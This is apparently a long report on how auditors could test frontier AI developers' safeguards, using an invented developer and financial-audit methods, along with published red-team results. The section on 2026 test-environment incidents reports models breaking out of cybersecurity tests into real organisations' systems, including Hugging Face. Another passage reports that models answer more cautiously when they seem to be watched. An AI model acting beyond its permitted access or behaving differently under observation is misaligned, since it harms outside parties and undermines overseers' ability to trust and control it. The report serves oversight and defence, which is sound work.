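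An AI developer can use the COSO framework with little change, but it has no equivalent of GAAP that defines a safeguard failure. Larkfield's auditor can establish that someone is responsible for the filter, reviews its logs and reports failures to the board, but must rely on Larkfield's own definition of a failure.

Accounting is less exact than the subscription example suggests. Banks estimate how many borrowers will default, and honest experts disagree about those estimates. The PCAOB standard allows a wider range of reasonable results for "soft information" such as forecasts. Criteria for AI safeguards therefore only need to be precise enough that an auditor could find a claim false.

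### The wording of current safety frameworks

Developers' published safety frameworks are the obvious source of criteria. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compared twelve of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve describe safeguards for models in use, eleven describe security for model weights, and nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The table marks up wording from three of the frameworks, in the versions METR compared in December 2025.

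| Wording | What an auditor can test | What an auditor cannot test as written |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, on models with "High" capability: "robust and effective safeguards that sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm" | Whether the safeguards were in place before release, as the framework requires | "Robust", "effective" and "sufficiently minimize" |
| Anthropic, on when a model needs stronger safeguards: it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use weapons of mass destruction | "Basic technical backgrounds", because the policy gives an undergraduate science or engineering degree as an example and testers can recruit such people | "Significantly" |
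| Google DeepMind, on a similar threshold: the model gives "low to medium resourced actors" help that adds "expected harm at severe scale" in "reference scenarios" | Whether staff ran the reference scenarios, if the company wrote them down beforehand | "Expected harm", which depends on guesses about how many people would attempt an attack and how many would succeed |

The capability thresholds matter to an audit of safeguards because they determine when a developer must have the safeguards in place. An auditor who can't tell whether a model crossed the threshold also can't tell whether the developer broke its own rule by releasing the model without the safeguards.

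OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons comes closest to a usable criterion. A model crosses it if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with the tools available in 2021, that enables them to create a known threat. An experimenter could give one group of novices the model and another group only 2021 tools, set both groups the same harmless stand-in task and compare the results. Suppose 19 percent of the novices with the model finish the task, compared with 12 percent of those without it. The threshold doesn't specify whether a difference of seven percentage points is "meaningful", so the developer should write down before the experiment how large a difference would count.

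A developer could settle such points in supporting documents, and an auditor would ask for them. Some developers prefer loose wording. Microsoft, for example, defends qualitative thresholds in its framework as more flexible while understanding of the risks is still developing. That is a fair reason to avoid false precision, and the attestation standards allow qualitative criteria. But a threshold is still too vague if two competent assessors would apply it differently to the same model.

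Quantitative thresholds don't make a claim testable if the developer can ignore them. xAI's framework relies heavily on quantitative thresholds and metrics, but says only that the company "may utilize" them. An auditor could not report a breach of that sentence, because it allows xAI to use them or not.

### "Operating as intended"

The Accord's outside auditor is to check that controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are intended to do, so it can set the standard they must meet.

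Suppose Larkfield designs its filter to block any request that contains one of fifty listed pathogen names. The auditor sends thousands of requests with those names, and the filter blocks every one. A user who describes the 1918 influenza virus without naming it gets through, but the filter was never meant to catch that. The auditor can truthfully confirm that the control operates as intended, although it would barely slow down a determined attacker.

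The phrase fits operating effectiveness better than design effectiveness, and a Section 404 audit covers both. On a more generous reading, "intended" refers to the purpose, in this case keeping weapons help from users, and the word list fails. The Accord's text does not settle which reading is correct. According to Webindia123, the document also promises public confidence that "the technology", and not just the controls, is operating as intended, a much larger claim than the one the auditor is to check.

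An accountant bound by the attestation standards has some protection against a trivial test. If the claim is about stopping weapons help, a criterion that ignores unnamed pathogens is incomplete, because it omits a factor that would change the conclusion. But Larkfield could narrow the claim to the fifty named pathogens, which would make the criterion complete. The Accord also lets a company use an "evaluator" who might not follow these standards.

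*Earned Trust through AI System Assurance* (2024), a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, recommended that auditors check developers' claims and also apply substantive criteria, drawn up with broad outside input, whatever the developer had claimed. Larkfield's word list would then fail the audit even if Larkfield had promised nothing more. The agency acknowledged that much of the work of writing such standards remained, and said that auditors without agreed standards should show their methods so that others could judge those methods.

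### Publishing criteria first and standardising them later

Developers can reply that they don't need to wait for an AI version of GAAP. Under the PCAOB standard, a company can write its own criteria if the auditor finds them suitable, and two companies can measure the same thing differently. For example, one might judge customer satisfaction by resolved complaints and another by repeat purchases. If each developer published its criteria, outsiders could at least see whose criteria were lenient, and standard-setters could later adopt the best ones.

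Sustainability reporting offers a partial precedent. Auditors long used a general standard, ISAE 3000, to check companies' environmental figures. FM magazine's *IAASB approves new global sustainability assurance standard* reported that the international board had approved a dedicated standard, ISSA 5000, to replace it for that purpose. In the United States, the AICPA is proposing its own sections on sustainability information, and a February 2026 draft would also revise AT-C 105 and 205, according to the Journal of Accountancy. These standards cover how auditors do the work, while separate reporting rules define a correct emissions figure. AI safety needs reporting rules of this kind at least as much.

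Work on shared AI criteria has barely started. The Accord's January deadline covers only internal standards. The EU code of practice requires companies that sign its safety chapter to define "measurable" risk tiers, but lets them choose the measures. Singer and colleagues write in *Trust but Verify* that California still has to decide how detailed a developer's framework should be.

Auditors are already selling related services. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a joint offering from the AICPA and AIUC, an AI assurance company. It combines SOC 2, a common examination by accountants of a technology company's controls, with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. This experience is useful, but assessing an agent that a business buys is a much smaller task than assessing all of a frontier developer's safeguards. Desai, whose own firm sells AI assurance, also warns that until the rules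 improve, two developers could meet the Accord through assessments of very different rigour.

Publishing criteria first seems right, mainly because the alternative is to publish none. But this helps outsiders only if developers publish both the definitions and the pass marks, and set them before seeing the results.

### Rewriting Larkfield's two claims

Larkfield's managers have to do the rewriting themselves, because the auditor may not take over responsibility for the claim. In the filter claim, "stops" suggests that the filter never fails, "serious help" has no definition, and nothing identifies the model, the products or the dates. A version that an auditor could test might read:

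> From 1 January to 30 June 2027, Larkfield's misuse filter screened every answer that Model L gave through the company's app and programming interface, except those to vetted biology customers. In monthly tests by outside biologists who had no part in building the filter, it blocked at least 99 percent of answers containing serious help when testers asked openly, and at least 95 percent when each tester spent up to 40 hours disguising requests. "Serious help" means a correct answer, detailed enough for a biology graduate to act on, to any question on Larkfield's restricted list, which covers 30 named pathogens.

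An auditor could test each of these sentences and find it false. Readers also learn, as they could not from the website, that up to one in twenty dangerous answers may reach a patient attacker. They can now debate whether that rate is acceptable, which is a separate judgment.

The claim still doesn't cover an attacker who collects the same help in small pieces, none of which counts as serious by itself. Larkfield must either add a test for this or say plainly that the claim excludes it. An auditor might find the exclusion large enough to make the criteria incomplete.

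The weights claim needs more work, because "safe" has no limit and "organised criminals" could mean two teenagers or a syndicate with a payroll. Larkfield's first attempt might be:

> On 30 June 2027, Larkfield's controls over every copy of Model L's weights met all 60 requirements of its published security standard. The standard is designed to stop a criminal group of ten skilled people who have $1 million and six months but no help from inside the company.

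The first sentence is testable if the 60 requirements are specific, for example that two named employees must approve any export of the weights. The second sentence brings back the trouble with "operating as intended", since a standard can aim to stop a criminal group and be far too weak to do it. Excluding inside help is a mistake too, because criminals bribe employees. A better second sentence would be:

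> Outside specialists tried to copy the weights and failed. They had the resources of a criminal group (ten skilled people, $1 million and six months) and the access that one bribed employee could give them.

Larkfield could also replace its own standard with the graded security levels published by RAND, a research organisation, so that readers could compare the company with other developers. Either way, the auditor can check whether the specialists had the resources and access described, and whether they failed. One failed attempt doesn't show that the next group would fail, so Larkfield should take the word "safe" off its website.

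## Testing whether controls exist, fit their purpose and were followed

Larkfield, the invented developer, now claims that its misuse filter screened every answer Model L gave ordinary customers from January to June 2027. An auditor can't read millions of answers, so they work out which controls make the claim true, check that those controls are fit for that purpose, and gather evidence that people and software followed them throughout the six months. Financial auditors have a settled procedure for this, which suits a developer's routine controls well but can't establish whether the filter makes the right decisions.

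### Choosing which controls to test

As in a financial audit under the PCAOB standard, the auditor works from the top down, starting by asking what could go wrong. At Larkfield, the equivalent of a wrong figure in the accounts is an answer containing serious help that reaches a user. This could happen if someone launched a new version of Model L without connecting the filter, if an engineer loosened the filter to stop complaints from microbiology students, or if an employee with too much access switched it off. The monitoring software might also raise an alert about a suspicious customer that nobody reads.

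Larkfield has a routine control for each of these problems. Before a launch, the head of safety signs a form confirming that the tests are complete and the filter is connected. A second engineer and a biosecurity specialist approve every change to the filter before it goes live. Managers carry out an access review every three months, in which they go through the list of people who can alter the filter and remove anyone who no longer needs that access. An analyst looks at each alert within four hours and records a decision.

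The auditor looks at company-wide controls before these four, because good ones can reduce the testing needed on lower-level controls. A chief executive who reviews a monthly chart of blocked answers might notice that the filter had stopped altogether, but not that one product had bypassed it for a day. A central gateway that withholds any answer the filter has not checked is much more precise. If the gateway works, the auditor does not have to test the filter's connection to each product.

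The auditor must also evaluate whether top managers support good control and whether the board understands what it oversees. Managers can override controls, so financial auditors look closely at unusual accounting entries made late in the reporting period. The equivalent at Larkfield is an exception that the chief executive grants the night before a launch. The auditor should ask for a list of all such exceptions and read every one.

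### Following one change through the company

The auditor then does a walkthrough, following one filter change from the first request until it took effect and questioning each person involved. The change might be an edit in March that stopped the filter from blocking questions about vaccine storage. The most useful questions go beyond that change, such as what happens when the biosecurity specialist is on holiday, or whether anyone has asked the person to skip a test. An engineer might reply that urgent changes go live at once and are approved afterwards, an exception that appears nowhere in the written procedure.

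A walkthrough also tests design. Larkfield's alert handling would have a design flaw if the night analyst could read alerts but had no authority to suspend an account. The access review would also have a design flaw if its list left out contractors.

Under the PCAOB standard, a walkthrough in which the auditor questions staff, observes their work and inspects documents is ordinarily enough to judge a control's design. That seems reasonable for sign-offs and access lists, but it is not enough for the filter, because nobody can tell from the documentation whether the filter will stop a user who disguises a request. The auditor also needs people to try to defeat the filter.

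### Gathering evidence that staff followed the controls

The PCAOB standard ranks four ways of checking that a control operated, from the weakest evidence to the strongest: asking staff, watching them, reading their records and repeating the control.

Suppose Larkfield's analysts say they read every alert within four hours. The auditor can watch them work for a morning, but people tend to be careful when watched. Records of alerts from February are better evidence, because the analysts did not know which ones the auditor would choose. The best evidence comes from having a second expert judge a batch of old alerts without seeing the original decisions, so that the auditor can compare the two sets of decisions.

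| Larkfield's control | Records to read | How to repeat the control |
|---|---|---|
| Release sign-off | The signed form and the test results available at that time | Check each condition on the form against the results |
| Filter change approval | Both approvals, with times showing that they came before the change | Run the old and new filters on the same test questions |
| Access review | The managers' decisions and the date each removal took effect | Compare the live access list with current staff and contractor records |
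| Alert handling | The alert, the analyst's notes and the time of the decision | Have a second expert judge the alert afresh |

The auditor needs more evidence for riskier controls, and ordinarily needs less evidence to conclude that a control failed than to conclude that it worked. For example, finding three former employees who can still edit the filter may be enough to conclude that the control for removing access failed, but finding three whose access ended on time is little evidence that it worked.

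### What a random sample can establish

Auditors rarely check every item. Suppose Larkfield removed access from 900 people during the period, and the auditor picks 60 of them at random and finds that all 60 removals happened on time. Some of the other 840 removals could still have been late.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n random items contain no failures is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). When the auditor finds no failures in the sample, this value is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate, because if the true rate were any higher, a sample with no failures would occur less than one time in 20.

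| Random items tested, all without failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| About 3 million | 0.0001%, or one in a million |

If the auditor finds no failures, the bound is close to three divided by the number of items tested, except in very small samples. The size of the population hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of it, so 60 removals are about as informative out of 900 as out of 90,000. If the auditor finds one failure among the 60, the bound rises from 4.9 to about 7.7 percent. The PCAOB standard for these audits says that more extensive testing gives more evidence but sets no sample size, so the auditor has to decide what failure rate is tolerable and choose the sample to match.

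Sampling suits access removals, vetting files and response times for alerts. There are many of them, a checker can mark each one right or wrong, and Larkfield can probably tolerate failures in a few percent of cases if another control covers those cases. For example, a former employee who keeps access to the filter for an extra week still needs two colleagues to approve a change. Release sign-offs are too few to sample. If Larkfield launched three versions of Model L in the period, the auditor should read all three sign-off files.

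A computer can check whether the filter ran on every answer by matching the log of answers against the log of filter verdicts, so no sampling is necessary. Checking whether the verdicts were right takes an expert. If a biologist needed two minutes per answer, a sample of three million answers would take 100,000 hours, or about 50 years of full-time work. Even that sample would reveal little if only one answer in 100,000 contained serious help, because it would include only about 30 dangerous answers. The formula also assumes that failures are random, but an attacker searches for requests that get past the filter.

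A sample can't include anything missing from the list it is drawn from. If the auditor picks filter changes from Larkfield's approval tickets, the sample will miss any change that engineers made without a ticket. The auditor should instead start from the software's own log of changes and look for a matching approval for each entry.

### Records and weekly changes

Most of these tests depend on records made at the time. If the head of safety fills in a March sign-off form in July, the form isn't reliable evidence that the sign-off happened in March. The auditor therefore needs timestamps that the system records automatically and the people under review can't edit.

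Companies can also delete logs before auditors need them. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) includes an invented audit finding in which a company deleted key conversation data under its standard retention rules before investigators could use it. The suggested remedy mentions keeping flagged sessions for 90 days. That might be enough for an investigation, but Larkfield's January records would be gone before an auditor arrived in July. Keeping every conversation for a year would create a privacy problem, so Larkfield could instead keep the time, the filter version and the verdict for every answer, and the full text only for flagged ones.

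Automated controls are usually easier to audit than human ones because they don't fail through fatigue. Under the PCAOB standard, an auditor who has tested an automated control can rely on that result in later years without retesting if the company has good controls over program changes and the auditor confirms that the program has not changed. This approach works well for a program that calculates interest, though even that program's output depends on the table of rates it reads.

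Larkfield changes its filter every week, so it used about 26 versions between January and June. A test of the March version is weak evidence about the May version. Even an unchanged filter can become less effective when Larkfield updates Model L, because the new model may phrase dangerous answers in ways that are new to the filter.

A practical approach is to audit how Larkfield changes the filter. Before each version goes live, Larkfield could run it on a fixed set of test questions and block the launch if it scores below a chosen threshold. The auditor can read all 26 results, then rerun the test on a few stored versions to confirm the scores. This works only if Larkfield keeps the old versions. Larkfield also needs to add new questions regularly, since engineers may end up tuning the filter to the old ones.

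The opinion under Section 404 applies to a single date, which would be dangerous to copy. Managers can replace a bad control before that date, and if the new one has run long enough to test, the auditor doesn't have to test the old one for that opinion. Under the same rule, Larkfield could run a poor filter until September, replace it in October and get a clean opinion in December. Larkfield can't take back an answer it gave in June, so its filter claim rightly covers a period, and the auditor has to test the replaced versions too.

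### Management's own tests and internal audit

The company should test its controls before the outside auditor does. In 2007 the SEC issued separate guidance for managers on how to make the assessment that Section 404(a) requires. At Larkfield, the person responsible for each control might confirm every quarter that it ran, while colleagues from another department check a sample. The confirmations take little effort and remind people of their duties, but they are weak evidence, because the head of the filter team is unlikely to report that the team skips approvals.

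Many companies also have an internal audit team, which examines controls and reports to the board rather than to the managers whose work it checks. Gomez and colleagues describe the choices a frontier developer faces when creating one. They draw on auditing practice in banks and other industries, not on a trial at an AI company.

They divide the work into audits of models, of the systems around them, and of governance. A model audit might check whether a filter blocks dangerous answers under attack. Model audits give the most direct evidence of danger, but they need scarce experts and their findings go out of date quickly as users discover new jailbreaks. System audits, which cover safeguards such as access controls and logging, are cheaper, and ordinary IT auditors have most of the skills. Governance audits, which cover matters such as who may approve a release, are the cheapest and stay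 valid longest, but they can miss what engineers actually do. The credit-reporting company Equifax had risk registers and incident policies in 2017, yet it failed to fix known flaws that attackers then used.

Employees can audit sensitive systems without taking data outside the company, but outsiders may doubt a company's audit of itself. An outside firm looks more independent, but it knows less about the systems and the company must share its secrets with it. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent chief audit executive inside the company who brings in specialists for particular jobs.

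They treat a yearly audit as the normal minimum for high-risk areas. But they also cite an estimate that major AI models come out about every 110 days, so a yearly finding could be three releases out of date. For areas that change quickly, they suggest more frequent audits, continuous automated checks, and rapid reviews lasting six to eight weeks after something unexpected happens. Their sample plan sets aside 100 days for testing filters and 80 for incident response.

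Access matters as much as frequency. Gomez and colleagues argue that internal auditors need interviews and incident records to judge more than how a control looks on paper, and technical material such as logs and test results to say much about the model. Developers have good reason to fear leaks, so the paper suggests secure rooms from which nobody can copy data, and access limited by time and number of queries. If a developer still refuses access, the auditors should offer only limited assurance and explain how the missing evidence affects their conclusions.

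Under the PCAOB standard, how much of this work the outside auditor can reuse depends on how competent and how objective the people who did it are. Strength in one doesn't make up for weakness in the other. If the engineer who built Larkfield's filter can't judge it impartially, the auditor may not use that engineer's tests, however skilled the engineer is. The auditor must also do more of the work personally as the risk rises, and must either trace how things could go wrong or directly supervise the people who do.

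Larkfield's auditor could therefore accept many of internal audit's checks on access removals and repeat a few. For the release of a model that might help someone make a pathogen, the auditor should examine the evidence directly. Frontier developers have difficulty finding independent internal testers, because the people who understand a filter well enough to test it have often helped to build it. Gomez and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period before such people audit their former work. The White House Accord has no such rule, so an outside auditor might have to repeat much of what the Accord's internal teams do.

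### The 2026 test-environment incidents

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Nobody had asked the models to attack real targets, so these were not cases of misuse. But the failures involved network settings, credentials, logs and alerts, which are the sort of thing a controls audit covers, so the incidents are a useful check on whether the procedure would have helped.

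According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company told its models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the test machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside firm that built the tests. Claude models got into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which this happened, the earliest in April. It started looking on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day.

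A random sample of 60 of those runs would almost certainly have missed the problem. Only six of the 141,006 runs were bad, so the sample would have had about a 0.3 percent chance of including one. An auditor would have had to read about 55,000 runs to have a 95 percent chance of finding one. But an auditor who tried to open an outside website from one of the affected machines would have found the open connection in a minute. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs during the tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

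Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes another failed check. One test targeted a fictional company whose name matched a real website. Irregular normally looks for such matches but missed this one. It now wants to repeat the check before every run, since someone can register a new website at any time, and to agree each test's settings with its customers in writing. It also reports that such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and that they are hard for ordinary security software to detect because the models are supposed to be attacking something.

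If the work of a supplier like Irregular forms part of a company's controls, the PCAOB standard requires financial auditors to obtain evidence about the supplier's controls too. A report by the supplier's own auditor can provide that evidence, but only if the auditor tested the controls rather than just describing them. Such reports sometimes identify controls that work only if the customer does its part, and the customer's auditor then has to check that it did. At Anthropic, that would have meant asking who was responsible for cutting off internet access and who had confirmed that it was cut off.

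Meta's case seems to have had a similar cause. According to Shepparton News, Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access, and that it was still investigating. In a letter to Meta, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) also raised the question of how the company authorises weaker safeguards during tests. An auditor could readily examine that control by asking for the approval for each test run without the usual safeguards.

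OpenAI's incident was harder to prevent. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) contrasts the configuration errors at Meta and Anthropic with the previously unknown software flaw that OpenAI's models exploited to get online. The models then broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. But OpenAI's technical report also describes several more ordinary failings in the weeks before the incident.

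Many test runs shared one credential for an internal service. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity test but advised that the test could continue. On 5 July they found that models had gained administrator control of the service. They took the service offline and fixed the flaw they knew about, and testing resumed on 7 July. The next day the models were back on the internet by another route. The leaders responsible for incident response did not realise at the time how significant the earlier activity was.

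| Failure | Would ordinary audit tests probably have caught it? |
|---|---|
| Test machines were online when the developer believed they were not (Anthropic, Meta) | Yes, by trying the connection |
| A fictional target shared its name with a real website (Irregular) | Probably, by repeating the name check |
| Nobody reviewed test logs closely enough (Anthropic, Irregular) | Yes, by asking during a walkthrough who reads them and seeing the records |
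| Many test runs shared one credential (OpenAI) | Yes, in an access review |
| Staff let a test continue after an alert (OpenAI) | Perhaps, if a walkthrough showed that no clear rule said when to stop |
| Testing resumed two days after staff found a serious compromise (OpenAI) | Perhaps, if the auditor had asked beforehand who must approve a restart |
| Models exploited previously unknown software flaws (OpenAI) | No |

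These verdicts benefit from hindsight, and an auditor who visited in March might have found nothing wrong with tests that began in April. Catching a failure also doesn't always prevent the harm. OpenAI had removed the shared credential from new test runs, but the models still got out and broke into Hugging Face. At Anthropic, closing the internet connection would have prevented the harm.

OpenAI has since introduced a rule that is well suited to auditing. If monitoring software pages staff about a serious problem and they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. An auditor can compare the time of each page with the time of the decision, and trigger a few test alerts without warning. OpenAI also says its new monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. An auditor could check this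 by rerunning the monitor on the stored records, though a fairer test would use incidents that the monitor's designers had not studied.

Alert handling may be the hardest of the routine controls to keep up. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. If 30,000 alerts included six serious ones, a random sample of 60 would have about a 1 percent chance of including a serious one. The auditor should therefore read every alert that analysts graded as serious and take a separate random sample of those they dismissed. That sample can show whether analysts usually follow the procedure, but it will probably miss a single serious alert that they wrongly dismissed.

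## Testing safeguards against people who try to defeat them

To test Larkfield's misuse filter, user vetting and monitoring, the auditor needs people who try to beat them. The filter may handle ordinary customers well and still fail against the few who want help with a weapon, because they will try another approach when one is blocked. A front company writes its application to suit the people vetting it, and a careful attacker stays below the level at which monitoring raises an alert. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist who leads the AI research lab Transluce, told Krywko for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that reading random AI conversations doesn't let anyone anticipate new problems.

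### How repeated attempts add up

Suppose the filter stops 99.9 percent of attempts to get dangerous help, and each attempt has the same chance of success regardless of earlier ones. The chance that 1,000 attempts all fail is 0.999^1,000, or about 37 percent, so there is about a 63 percent chance that at least one gets through.

| Share of attempts stopped | Chance that at least one of 1,000 gets through | Attempts needed for an even chance |
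|---|---|---|
| 99% | More than 99.99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 63% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 9.5% | About 6,900 |

Some current models do worse than the first row when the attempts use known jailbreak techniques. Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI models, publishes results of safety tests in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In November 2026 the tracker put the chance that a single attempt gets help with chemical weapons at 5.7 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 12 attempts on Gemini 4 Neon and 50 on GPT-6.2 Astra.

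Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn. They most want a universal jailbreak, a bypass that works on many prohibited requests without being redesigned for each one. Suppose an attacker's first 700 attempts on Larkfield's filter fail, and the next one reveals a bypass that works four times in five. About 240 of the remaining 299 attempts will then succeed, although the simple calculation predicts fewer than one. The attacker can also share the bypass. Larkfield's average block rate across millions of conversations would barely change.

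Account bans help the defender. If Larkfield suspends an account after 20 blocked requests, an attacker needs 50 accounts to make 1,000 failed attempts, and user vetting affects how hard those accounts are to get. The auditor should therefore test the filter, the vetting and the monitoring together as well as separately.

Test results should also state how many attempts the attacker had. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's safety report for that model, includes a test that the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts. OpenAI ran this test on the model without its filters, so the result covers refusal training and not the whole product.

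### How far the comparison with fraud goes

Financial auditors also face people who hide things. Under PCAOB standards, they must discuss how managers could commit and conceal fraud, and vary their tests so that staff can't predict them. Larkfield's auditor can use these methods too, for instance by submitting a false application for vetted access without warning the reviewers. According to the same standards, a properly performed audit can still miss a fraud if documents are forged.

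But a fraud in last year's accounts has already happened when the auditor arrives, and has usually left traces. If a company invents $10 million in cash, its bank can confirm that the money isn't there. Someone who will attack Larkfield's filter next March has left nothing for the auditor to find, and may use a method nobody has thought of yet. Accounting fraud also usually requires influence over the books, whereas any user can attack a filter and practise on it for months after the audit ends.

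The developer may also conceal poor test results. Larkfield could commission five tests and show the auditor only the two with the best results. The auditor should ask for a list of every test that Larkfield commissioned, including those it stopped early, and check the list against payments to testing firms.

### What can serve as evidence

The most direct evidence comes from a red team, people hired to attack a system to find its weaknesses. A clean result means more the longer the team has tried. Suppose a team would find one reusable bypass per 100 hours of work on average, at a steady rate. It would have a 67 percent chance (e^−0.4) of finding none in 40 hours, and would need about 300 hours for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. Even then, the result applies to people with that team's skills and access. If 500 hobbyists each spend 20 hours on the filter after launch, they will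 put in a total of 10,000 hours.

Proving that a filter can be beaten is much easier than proving that it works. One bypass that the auditor can reproduce is enough, no matter how many hours other teams spent without finding one.

A model may also behave better when it recognises a tester. Krywko describes an experiment from August 2026 in which Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who seemed to be asking. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. The effects were small on average, but red teams should still use accounts that look like ordinary customers' accounts.

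A bug bounty extends the search to the public by paying anyone who reports a bypass. It brings in people whom no consultancy would hire, but the auditor can't easily tell how hard they tried. If Larkfield offers $500 and gets no reports, perhaps nobody tried. A lack of reports is better evidence that the safeguards work if the prize is large and Larkfield records how many people took part and for how long.

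Government institutes can offer expertise without depending on the developer for income. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, has tested many developers' safeguards by attacking them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. But the institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

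Test results for one type of misuse don't carry over to another. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies (2025) reported that it took five hours to get help with biological misuse, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Davies also found that a model's general ability explained only about 10 percent of the variation in its resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097), so an auditor can't assume that a more capable model is better protected.

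Live monitoring data show how the safeguards perform against real users, but only for misuse that someone notices. The usual measure of a monitor is recall, the share of dangerous exchanges that it flags. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports overall recall of 94.8 percent for biology and 80.6 percent for cybersecurity, on test sets that the company deliberately made difficult. Nobody can calculate recall for live traffic, because the monitor's records don't include the exchanges it missed. An auditor can approximate it by planting test accounts that behave like attackers and counting how many the developer catches.

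Repetition can favour the defender. A monitor that misses 19.4 percent of dangerous exchanges at random would miss three in a row less than 1 percent of the time. But if it misses them because the user has found a reusable bypass, it may miss all three.

OpenAI also reports that the cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. That number alone doesn't measure how many attackers the company stopped. OpenAI accepts that the stricter settings hinder some legitimate users.

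### Putting the evidence into a safety case

A safety case is a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have long written them. Larkfield's safety case might read as follows.

| Step in the argument | Evidence | Can an auditor test it? |
|---|---|---|
| An expert needs at least 100 hours to find a reusable bypass | Red-team records | Partly: a faster success disproves it, but slow teams don't prove it |
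| The search sets off alerts, and analysts suspend the account within a day | Planted test accounts | Yes, for the behaviour that the testers imitate |
| A suspended attacker can't easily open new accounts | False applications | Yes, for the false identities tried |
| Larkfield detects and fixes a working bypass within three days | Incident records and drills | Yes, for bypasses that Larkfield learns about |
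| Three days of access are too few to help someone make a pathogen | Biologists' judgement | Only by asking other biologists |

OpenAI makes this type of argument for GPT-5.6. It says that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps and that its safeguards place barriers along the whole chain. The argument is attractive to an auditor because no single safeguard has to be perfect. But anyone who can search for a bypass without setting off alerts gets past both the second and third steps in Larkfield's table.

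The auditor also has to check whether the barriers fail independently. If a filter misses 5 percent of attacks and a monitor misses 20 percent, together they miss 1 percent if their failures are unrelated, but 5 percent if every attack that gets past the filter also gets past the monitor. OpenAI trains its models' refusals separately from its misuse filters to make shared failures less likely. An auditor could test whether this worked by trying every known bypass on each barrier alone.

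### Test results from 2026

Most of the tests below are of OpenAI's models, because OpenAI has published unusually detailed results. It described the institute's test of GPT-5.5 in that model's system card. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, ranks models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak them reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks.

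| Tester and model | Effort and access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, GPT-5.5 | Six hours of expert work to develop the attack | One universal jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied |
| UK AI Security Institute, GPT-5.6 | Several rounds, with sight of the safety monitor's reasoning and OpenAI's exact policy wording | Universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round before launch, often within hours |
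| Four private red teams, GPT-5.6 | More than a month, also with sight of the monitor's reasoning | OpenAI addressed all their findings before launch |
| OpenAI's automated attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol | Computing equal to more than 700,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip | With the best universal jailbreak, an attacker could complete 10 percent of a set of cyber tasks, then none after fixes |
| FAR.AI, four models (July) | The same conditions for each | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held; Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300 |
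| Four private red teams, GPT-6 Astra (September) | Feedback on which layer had blocked an attempt | No jailbreak that met the severity criteria |
| SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, GPT-6 Astra | A set of harmful and harmless biology requests | The model refused 82.9 percent of requests it should refuse (GPT-5.6 Sol: 66.2) and allowed 95.3 percent of harmless ones (GPT-5.6 Sol: 99) |

After the GPT-5.5 test, OpenAI made several changes to the safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final setup because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration problem. OpenAI also reports that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from its other outside campaigns. That is good evidence that the fixes worked on attacks OpenAI already knew about, but an auditor would have to add that the institute never confirmed the safeguards customers received.

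GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards held in FAR.AI's test in the same month that OpenAI reported that the institute had repeatedly defeated the GPT-5.6 safeguards. Both results can be correct, because the institute could see things that real attackers can't, and before launch OpenAI fixed the specific jailbreaks the institute had reported. The institute still expected further testing to find similar ones. But an auditor with only FAR.AI's result would have given readers a much more reassuring picture than one with only the institute's.

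The GPT-6 Astra results suggest real improvement. OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests on a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The four private teams' clean result is limited, because a jailbreak counted only if it got the model to do things OpenAI's policies forbid without making it much less capable. OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop cyberattacks, and the company then added protections against them.

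A shared scale for grading jailbreaks would make phrases like "no qualifying jailbreak" easier to compare between companies. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) describes one proposed by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. It would grade each jailbreak by how much capability the attacker gains, how widely the jailbreak works and how easy it is to use, much as security teams already score software flaws.

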